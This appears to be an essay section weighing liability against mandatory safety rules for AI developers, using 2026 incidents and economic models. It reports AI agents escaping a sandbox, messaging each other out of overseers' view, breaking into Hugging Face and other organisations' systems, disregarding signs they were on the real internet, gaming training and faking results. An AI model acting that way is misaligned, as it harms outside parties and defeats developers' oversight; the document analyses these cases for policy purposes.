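Anthropic has published some of the most detailed assessments of its own risks. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

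Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from the automation of research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report, along with some unpublished material, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion.

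METR criticised the company's argument that the risk was very low but did not offer its own probability, so this is close to an independent estimate from the same evidence, but not quite one. A risk can be very low even when a company argues for that badly. "Very low" also has no agreed numerical meaning, so two people could both use it and differ by a factor of ten.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend and does not want. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's new risk report, also found that the company was less sure of its conclusion about automated research, because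 its models now did too well on the relevant tests for the results to be informative.

The August report also disclosed a mistake about biological and chemical weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic had relied on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover some of the company's traffic until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and it later revised its rating for known types of weapon.

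For those months, Anthropic relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. This may have raised the actual risk only slightly, since contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want a biological weapon. But the gap shows how a developer can be careful about what its model might do and still underestimate the risk because it hasn't checked that its precautions work.

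### The 2026 incidents

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack into computers. They switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything it can do, and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain it. In 2026 this containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" its sandbox. In July, however, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) escaped the sandbox through previously unknown vulnerabilities and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

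Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so their findings are better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's judgement.

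OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The earliest incident dated from April. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

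In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

| Developer | What it relied on | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sandbox that would contain the agents | They escaped and attacked outside systems |
| OpenAI | Agents that could not communicate | About 1,200 of them shared a message board |
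| Anthropic | Tests without internet access | The connection was open |
| Anthropic | Audits before release to reveal serious misalignment | The audits "did not warn us" |

In each row, a later event contradicted the developer's belief about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a probability for any of these beliefs, and a company can rely on a sandbox while thinking there is a 5% chance that it will fail.

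#### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's response to the evidence it had before July is a better guide to its judgement than the breach itself. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

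Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees and says that, in hindsight, some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

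This resembles Feynman's more charitable explanation of the Shuttle managers' risk estimates. People in the same company can estimate a risk differently, and liability's effect on precautions depends on the estimate of whoever decides on them. If the engineers' estimate has t = 0.9 but their managers never hear it, the company may behave as if t were 0.3.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may well have been rare, but impossible-looking tasks were common in this test, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The company worked this out only during its investigation, although the information was already in its earlier results.

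### How much can a failure prove?

Suppose a developer estimates its yearly risk of an accident at 0.5%, and an observer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1%. If an accident happens the next year, the observer should raise the probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 67%. The accident is therefore some evidence that the developer was overconfident, but far from proof.

The Challenger accident was much stronger evidence because the managers' estimate of the risk was so low. A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'. So a single failure can discredit an extremely low estimate, but not a moderately low one. If a developer publishes no estimate, a failure can't show in this way that it was overconfident.

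Judging whether a developer was overconfident also requires knowing how many tests it ran. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If the company had predicted 1 in 10,000, it would have expected about 14 such runs and would have overestimated the risk.

That average can mislead because most of those runs did not put the model in such a confusing situation. When Anthropic recreated one in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The overall risk therefore depended heavily on how often someone set up a test wrongly. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

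METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With so many incidents, it is hard to dismiss the OpenAI attack as an isolated event, but the list doesn't show how many incidents the developers had expected.

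Some well-informed outsiders had not expected the attack either. One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had come as a surprise. OpenAI's estimate may have fit the evidence at first, and the company may have erred only when it discounted the warnings of May and June. Alternatively, the whole field may have been too optimistic.

#### Do the corrections all go one way?

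A pattern of revisions can reveal bias even when nobody has published a probability. If a developer's estimates are unbiased, upward and downward revisions should cancel out on average, because a developer that expects to raise its estimate next year should raise it now.

Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", but its models became more capable in the meantime, so the risk itself may have risen. Its changing explanation of the hacking incidents is more useful evidence, because the events stayed the same. On 30 July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

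The later assessment was less favourable on both points. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. When it reran the most recent model from earlier points in the same test, the model usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed.

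Both corrections went in the direction one would expect from an overconfident developer. But there are only two, both from one company that had hurried to publish its first account. The company also made the corrections itself, which an indifferent developer would have had little reason to do.

### What about the warnings, precautions and pauses?

One objection to calling AI developers overconfident is that some of them have warned of grave risks from their own technology. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. That would make him more worried than most of his field, since the median estimate for an extinction-level event in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts was 5%.

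Developers have also taken precautions before they were sure they needed them, which an overconfident developer would be less likely to do. Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025, for example, and explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that its new model was dangerous enough to require them, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI similarly requires extra monitoring of its Astra-class models because they "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

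Anthropic had slowed some of its work before any of the incidents became public. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it describes discarding three days of training in February after a model began to game its training process. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

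This is good evidence that the company took seriously the risks it had noticed. But the same account concedes that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence there. A developer that is well calibrated about a danger it studies every day can still be badly overconfident about one it has never considered.

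After the incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, and it described the delays to its research as significant.

The hold on that run counts against overconfidence, because OpenAI accepted a delay while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. Anthropic has no plans to release its powerful Model 2, although Axios notes that the company isn't slowing development broadly. OpenAI's hold came after the Hugging Face attack, however, so it is evidence of the company's caution in August, not of how safe it thought its models were in June, when staff saw no need to stop the test. Anthropic likewise wrote in August that better cybersecurity was even more urgent than it had previously believed.

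A developer can choose a costly pause without being calibrated, because it only has to think the benefit is greater than the cost. If a pause costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of expected harm, a developer that has to pay for the harm will pause even at t = 0.5, because it still expects the pause to prevent $150 million of harm. The pauses are therefore evidence against extreme overconfidence, of the kind Feynman found among the Shuttle's managers, but much weaker evidence against moderate overconfidence.

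### Can a developer think the industry is dangerous and its own models safe?

Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of eventual catastrophe is compatible with a very low risk from this year's models. His estimate covers what AI might do in the future, whoever builds it, while Anthropic's risk reports assess particular models over a limited period.

The views are harder to reconcile if every developer holds them about the same period. One developer could be right to rate its own risk below its rivals' because it takes more care. But suppose five equally dangerous developers all accept a 10% chance that one of them will cause a catastrophe, which implies a risk of about 2% each. If each puts its own risk at 0.5%, their estimates imply a total risk of about 2.5%. If the 10% is correct, their average belief factor is about 0.25.

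The business owners in the survey were more confident about their own firms than about similar ones. It is hard to tell whether AI developers show the same pattern, because they don't publish estimates of their own risk and the industry's risk for the same events and the same period. If they did, anyone could easily test for overconfidence, without waiting for an accident, by adding up the developers' estimates of their own risk and comparing the total with their estimates for the industry.

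Some developers may go ahead for a different reason. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots but then realised that they were coming "whether I do it or not" and preferred to be a participant. A person who reasons this way may have an accurate view of the danger. Liability can still influence him, because he would have to pay for the harm his own model caused, even if a rival would otherwise have caused similar harm.

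### Sincere error or strategic understatement?

Developers have an interest in publishing low estimates of risk. A company writes its own risk report for customers, investors and legislators, so it may choose the more reassuring of two defensible wordings. Some banks appear to have done the same with numbers when regulators relied on their internal risk models. A developer that understates the risk in public may still know the true risk privately, and if it is solvent, liability can still deter it.

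The 2026 incidents look mostly like honest mistakes. OpenAI's agents gained control of parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and the company had to rebuild some of its infrastructure, lock away a family of models and delay training. A company that expected its sandbox to fail would have had good reason to protect itself. Anthropic gained nothing from an internet connection it didn't know was open, and it looked for the problem and disclosed it before the affected organisations had noticed anything.

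Anthropic reports that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Under such pressure, people may honestly come to believe whatever lets the work continue. Someone who later read their messages would find no lies, because they believed their low estimates of the risk and had little time to question them.

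Investigators would need internal records from before an incident to tell these explanations apart. They could check whether staff had recorded higher risk estimates than the company published, which would suggest the understatement was strategic, or had made no estimate. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks.

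## Can mandatory precautions correct for overconfidence?

A mandatory precaution works even on a developer that sees no risk in its model, as long as the developer expects to pay a penalty for disobeying. The penalty applies whether or not an accident happens, so the developer's own risk estimate doesn't affect its decision to comply. The regulator's estimate matters instead, because the regulator has to choose the right precaution and may know less about the model than the developer does.

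### Prices and sanctions

In the running example, monitoring costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the law requires monitoring, inspectors visit half of all developers each year, and any developer they find without it pays a fine of $150 million. Going without monitoring then costs an expected $75 million a year in fines. The next table shows how much each rule, taken on its own, makes monitoring appear to save:

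| Belief factor (t) | Strict liability | Negligence | Legal requirement with fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $80m | $100m | $75m |
| 0.5 | $40m | $50m | $75m |
| 0.1 | $8m | $10m | $75m |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $75m |

A calibrated developer has slightly less reason to buy monitoring under the fine than under liability, but the fine has the same effect at every t. Any penalty with an expected value of at least $60 million would be enough.

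This is usually called the difference between a price and a sanction, terms that come from the law professor Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984). A price is what people pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction is what they suffer for doing something it forbids. Strict liability is a price, because a developer may run its model without monitoring if it pays for the harm. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary for students by Living Economics, explains that a person's costs jump as soon as they enter the forbidden zone under a sanction, but that a price causes no such jump.

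Under negligence, liability also jumps when a developer takes less than due care, but the developer pays only if there is an accident, so it discounts the jump by t. A developer that lacks the required monitoring owes the fine even if there is no accident.

Living Economics notes that prices have an advantage when the cost of complying differs a lot between firms, because each firm can decide for itself whether a precaution is worth buying. That advantage shrinks when firms underestimate the risks.

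#### Will the developer expect to pay?

The developer can still be overconfident about avoiding detection. If it thinks inspectors have only a 30% chance of finding out, it expects to pay $45 million a year and goes without monitoring. But experience corrects this mistake much faster than a mistake about the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that faces a 50% chance of inspection each year has only a 3% chance of going five years without one, whereas a developer that faces a 1% chance of an accident each year has a 95% chance of going five years without an accident.

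The fine also deters a judgment-proof developer that can afford $150 million but could never pay for the $10 billion accident. If inspectors enforce the requirement well, an overconfident developer can no longer save money by skipping a precaution that its careful rivals buy.

Living Economics adds that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable penalty, so the choice of standard may matter more than the exact size of the fine. One reason is that people who accept a norm feel a psychological penalty for breaking it, as Cooter discusses in *Expressive Law and Economics*. But a developer that doesn't believe in the danger may not think the rule is reasonable, so the firms that most need the rule could have the least respect for it.

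An overconfident developer may also do the minimum that satisfies an inspector. Suppose a token monitoring system costs $5 million a year, passes inspection and cuts the risk only to 0.8%. The full system costs $55 million more and prevents another $60 million of harm. Under strict liability, a calibrated developer buys the full system, but a developer with t = 0.5 expects only $30 million of extra benefit and buys the token one. The requirement therefore corrects for overconfidence only in the parts of a precaution that inspectors can check.

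### Testing first, then approval

Requiring monitoring leaves open whether a model should be on the market at all. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study that decision when the developer is more optimistic than society. They conclude that a regulator should require a limited trial of a risky model, then approve or withdraw it based on the results.

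Their model has two periods and one developer, which has already built an AI system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or beta test it with a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information about harm to the public. In the second period, the developer releases the system widely or withdraws it. Nobody knows the true harm at the start, and the developer expects less of it than society does.

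#### Why charging for actual harm fails

If the developer shared society's beliefs, making it pay for all the harm that occurred would lead to the best decisions about both testing and release. This charge is strict liability in the form of a tax. When beliefs differ, the developer's expected gain from a release exceeds society's by

(N + χ) × [E_s(φ²) − E_d(φ²)] × µ.

Here N is the number of households, µ is the number of users, and φ² is the harm that each user's adoption causes to each household. The developer suffers a fraction χ of what a household suffers. E_s and E_d are the averages that society and the developer expect. If society's estimate is correct, the whole expression equals (1 − t) times the expected harm.

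Suppose a model is worth $70 million a year and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $200 million of harm a year. The expected harm is $100 million, so releasing it costs society a net $30 million a year on average. A developer with t = 0.5 thinks there is only a 25% chance that the model is harmful. It expects to pay $50 million in damages and make a net gain of $20 million, so it releases the model. The $50 million gap between the developer's expected gain and society's expected loss is half of the expected harm, as the formula implies.

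#### Why a charge in advance depends on the developer's belief

The regulator could instead use its own estimate to charge the developer $100 million before release. The developer would then hold the model back no matter what it believed. In this simple case, the regulator doesn't need to know t.

Guerreiro and colleagues identify two complications. One is that the developer may suffer some of the harm, as OpenAI did when its agents damaged its own research systems. Suppose $10 million of the $100 million harm would fall on the developer. The regulator should charge a calibrated developer the other $90 million. A developer with t = 0.5 counts only $5 million of its own loss, so the regulator should charge it $95 million. If the regulator sets the charge by asking developers what they believe, the optimistic developer can save $5 million by pretending to be more worried than it is.

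The other complication is that an optimistic developer expects good results, so it overrates what it will gain from the trial and wants to expose too many people to it. In the example, society sees a 50% chance that the model will prove harmless and bring in $70 million a year, which is worth $35 million on average. The developer sees a 75% chance, worth $52.5 million. If quadrupling the number of users would double the chance of a useful result, the developer's trial will be 2.25 times as large as it should be. Correcting this would take a further charge that also depends on the developer's secret belief.

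Even when developers' beliefs are secret, the regulator can still get the final release decision right by taxing all of a harmful model's revenue and leaving a beneficial model untaxed. Taxes fail only in the trial, because a single per-user rate has to suit developers with different beliefs.

#### Why required testing works in the model

Guerreiro and colleagues favour a policy in which the regulator limits the trial to the number of users that is best for society. Every developer in the model wants a larger trial than that, because each is at least as optimistic as society and counts little of the harm to other people. They all therefore test up to the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is.

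The trial in the example is expected to cost society about $300,000 if 1% of the usual number of people take part. If it reveals whether the model is harmful, the regulator can approve a harmless model and withdraw a harmful one. The expected gain to society is then $35 million a year from the second year on. Releasing the model untested has an expected loss of $30 million a year, and banning it produces no gain or loss.

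Financial regulators already run schemes of this kind. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its AI model Claude Mythos in April 2026, as the sort of trial their model predicts. Anthropic restricted the release without a regulator's order, but in the paper's model, developers run trials voluntarily only when they themselves expect a good deal of harm.

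A tax can produce the same result if it is harsh enough. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that is zero if the developer sells the right number of licences and otherwise takes all the developer's revenue. This is a sanction in Cooter's sense, although they call it a tax. It works because it leaves the developer no reason to act on its own estimate of the risk.

### What does this result rest on?

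Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. The regulator can lack information, but their model assumes its starting estimate is unbiased. If the developer's 25% estimate were correct in the example, releasing the AI model at once would gain $20 million in the first year, and a compulsory trial would give up nearly all of that. Franzoni, who treats both sides' beliefs as reasonable, would not accept society's estimate as the only measure of success. Society's estimate is a sensible measure when the developer is overconfident, but when the evidence is unclear, using it presumes that society is right, which is the point in dispute.

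The analysis also assumes only one developer, so the regulator never has to set a standard for firms with different risks, no rival gains from going first, and there is no selection effect. Adding competitors would give the regulator another reason to step in, but would also make the regulator's job harder.

A limited trial is safe in the model because harm rises with the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation or bad medical advice. But the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during the developers' own tests, and a single trial user might be able to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. In these cases, containment and the choice of participants would matter more than the size of the trial.

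The policy also depends on being able to withdraw the model. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator allow a model only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The decision then depends on the regulator's first estimate, because it cannot withdraw the model if that estimate proves wrong.

#### The 2023 version

The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reached a conclusion much more favourable to liability. It assumed that the developer and society agreed about the risks, and that the developer also chose how novel its system would be. More novel systems were more useful but had less predictable effects.

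Testing followed by approval was not enough in the 2023 model, because a developer that didn't have to pay for harm would still design something too risky, and the regulator could only accept or reject the result. Full liability led to the best design, testing and release. If the developer's liability could not exceed its revenue, combining liability with compulsory testing came close to the best outcome.

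Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had already replaced that combination with testing and approval. The later versions added disagreement about risk, which weakens liability, but left out developers' choice of how novel a system to build, which had weakened approval. If developers are optimistic and also choose how risky a system to build, there is little reason to expect either liability or approval to be enough alone. The 2026 result therefore supports adding approval to liability more than replacing liability with it.

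Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little, and courts can enforce damages.

### Who knows more about the risk?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the classic comparison of the two approaches, names four considerations: how much firms know compared with regulators, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

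For catastrophic AI risks, developers may be unable to pay for the harm and victims may be unable to sue, and both are reasons to favour regulation over liability. However, liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must be paid every year.

The main argument for liability is that firms know more about their risks than regulators do. A developer has seen its own training data, internal tests and failed safeguards, while a regulator may have seen only a summary. Under liability, the party with the best information decides what to do about the risk. Shavell assumes in his basic model that firms interpret this information correctly, but an overconfident developer misinterprets it.

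Accurate information is little help if the developer discounts it heavily enough. Suppose a developer measures its model's dangers perfectly but halves the result, so that t is always 0.5. Under strict liability, it will release a model worth $70 million whenever the true harm is below $140 million, which is a mistake whenever the harm exceeds $70 million. A regulator with much cruder but unbiased information would stop many of those mistaken releases. But it would also wrongly block some models that cause less than $70 million of harm, which the developer would have released.

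#### What if the regulator is wrong?

The example of five developers with independent estimates shows what a regulator's mistakes can cost. Suppose again that the model is worth $70 million, and that a single regulator's estimate is right on average with the same standard deviation as theirs, $30 million. It decides for all five. The next table compares a model that causes $100 million of expected harm with one that causes $40 million:

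| Who decides | Chance of a release, harmful model | Chance of a release, beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers under strict liability | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| One regulator, no liability | 16% | 84% |
| One regulator, with developers also liable | 9% | 84% |

The regulator wrongly allows the harmful model 16% of the time, compared with 58% under liability. But it also blocks the beneficial model 16% of the time, whereas under liability at least one of the five developers would almost certainly release it.

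Suppose all the harm and all the benefit come from the first release. Each mistake then costs society $30 million, and the regulator does better than liability if more than about 27% of such models are harmful. If the regulator's estimates were twice as noisy as the developers', it would make each kind of mistake 31% of the time and would do better than liability only if more than about 53% of the models were harmful. The quality of the regulator's information therefore makes a large difference even when the regulator has no bias.

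When each release causes separate harm, the regulator loses this advantage. It lets all five developers release the harmful model 16% of the time, for an average of 0.8 releases, the same as under liability. A regulator is therefore most useful against dangers that one careless developer can impose on everyone.

The regulator's estimate also has to be independent. If the regulator accepts each applicant's figures, it will approve the most optimistic developer, and the chance of a harmful release goes back to 58%. A regulator can also have its own biases. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the danger that dominant firms will shape the rules to suit themselves. An official might instead be too cautious, because the public will blame her for an accident but will rarely notice a useful product she kept off the market.

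In the last row of the table, the regulator and the developers check each other's mistakes. A harmful model reaches the market only if the regulator approves it and at least one developer expects to profit after paying damages. This cuts the chance of a harmful release to 9% without making the beneficial model noticeably less likely to appear.

### One standard for unlike firms

Regulators often can't tailor a requirement to each firm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only the range across all firms. The best single standard is then the right level of care for a firm with average risk, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

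Suppose three developers can each buy the $60 million monitoring system, which would cut their yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. Their accidents would cost $2 billion, $10 billion and $30 billion. Monitoring prevents $16 million of yearly harm at the first, $80 million at the second and $240 million at the third, so only the second and third should buy it. A requirement for all three produces a net benefit of $156 million a year. The benefit under strict liability depends on what the developers believe:

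| Belief factor of all three | Who buys monitoring under strict liability | Net benefit under strict liability | Net benefit under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Second and third | $200m | $156m |
| 0.5 | Third only | $180m | $156m |
| 0.2 | None | $0 | $156m |

Liability is better than the requirement here even at t = 0.5, because the largest risk is still obvious to the developer that creates it. The requirement becomes better when t falls below 0.25 and the third developer also stops buying monitoring. If a regulator could reliably identify low-risk firms, it could exempt the first developer and match the result that liability achieves when firms are calibrated.

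In Shavell's numerical example, whether liability or a mandatory standard works better depends on firms' assets and how often victims sue. Firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone is better than the standard alone. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard alone is better.

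### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A safety requirement can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

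The developer moves first, so if the law requires only the specialist to reach a minimum level of safety, the developer can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The finished product may then barely meet the minimum, which can be lower than the level the two companies would have reached without regulation.

In a simple case of their model, each unit of safety in the finished product earns $4 million, which the companies split equally, and a company that adds x units spends x² million dollars. The specialist takes part only if it can avoid a loss.

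| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist's finished product | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 2.0 | $3.00m | $3.00m |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | $3.60m | $0.36m |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | $3.19m | $3.19m |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add one unit of safety. A mandatory minimum of 1.8 units reduces final safety, even though the product already exceeds that minimum. The developer can stop investing because the specialist then has to add all 1.8 units itself, and the specialist loses most of its profit.

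Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety rises and both companies earn more than without regulation. Each benefits from the other's investment and can count on it because the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues find this across a range of cases. They also find that companies may renegotiate how they share revenue once they know the rules, which the simple case leaves out.

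This model includes neither overconfidence nor harm to outsiders, but it still gives a reason not to regulate only the companies that deploy AI. Regulating them alone can reduce care by the developer, whose risk estimate most needs correcting.

### A minimum standard with liability on top

Shavell concludes that using both mandatory precautions and liability is generally better than relying on one. Each firm then takes the legal minimum level of care or the level that liability leads it to choose, whichever is higher. More dangerous firms go beyond the minimum because they expect larger damages.

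The minimum can therefore be lower than it would be without liability. In Shavell's example, it falls from $86.12 to $70 when firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time. At $70, only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm have to spend more than they would have chosen to. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the best minimum stays at $86.12 because liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than that.

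Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion about negligence in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Firms that are unsure what a court will require may take too little care, and a regulatory minimum can correct this. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, too, would set the minimum lower than if regulation were used alone.

Shavell also considers firms that underestimate their risk. In an extension of the example, part of the harm depends on a technical fact that only the regulator knows. Firms assume this part is $10,000, its average value. If it is really $20,000, they underestimate the average harm by about 15%, which corresponds to a belief factor of 0.85. The best minimum then rises from $70 to $81, again with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of a lawsuit. Liability alone is still better than a single standard alone, so an error of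 this size supports a stricter minimum but not giving up liability. Shavell notes that regulation becomes better when the true harm is much larger than firms think.

The extension assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows, because the information is too complex or technical. An overconfident developer may instead hear the information but not believe that it applies to its own model.

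In the running example, a monitoring requirement also improves the developer's decision about whether to release. Under strict liability alone, a developer with t = 0.5 skips monitoring and expects to pay $50 million a year, when the true cost is $100 million. If it has to buy monitoring, it expects to pay $70 million ($60 million for the system and $10 million in damages), when the true cost is $80 million. Its error shrinks from $50 million to $10 million because there is less harm left to underestimate.

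Liability remains useful for risks that no rule covers. A regulator can require a precaution only after somebody has thought of it, and AI developers may discover new dangers before regulators have written rules for them. Suppose a developer that already has monitoring finds a $5 million fix that would halve the remaining $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it will pay for the fix if t is at least 0.5. Under a monitoring requirement alone, it would gain nothing from paying for the fix.

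This works only if developers who obey the regulator can still be held liable, which Shavell observes is the general legal principle. If legislators gave compliant developers immunity, the minimum standard would have to be as strict as it would be without liability, and even a calibrated developer would have little reason to exceed it.

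## How much do existing safety rules rely on the firm's own risk estimate?

A mandatory precaution corrects for overconfidence only if someone other than the developer decides when it applies. Under the American state laws on frontier AI, the developer decides, because it writes its own safety rules and the state can penalize it for breaking them but not for making them lenient. The European Union also relies heavily on developers' judgement, but its officials can overrule them.

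Banking regulators have tried something similar for much longer. They let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate their required capital, and later limited how far a low estimate could reduce that requirement.

### Who decides under the AI laws?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". In it, they must explain how they decide that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and what precautions they then take.

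The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. But it doesn't set a maximum allowed probability of catastrophe or require any particular safeguard.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. An earlier version, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, went further and would have banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. As in negligence law, a developer's sincere belief that its model was safe would not have been a defence.

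Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They brought the law into line with California's, and the final text has no such ban. Her objection had merit, since a developer could hardly have known in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable, but the final law leaves the developer to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

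The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

The EU AI Act covers more models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

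Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also leave a safety margin, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

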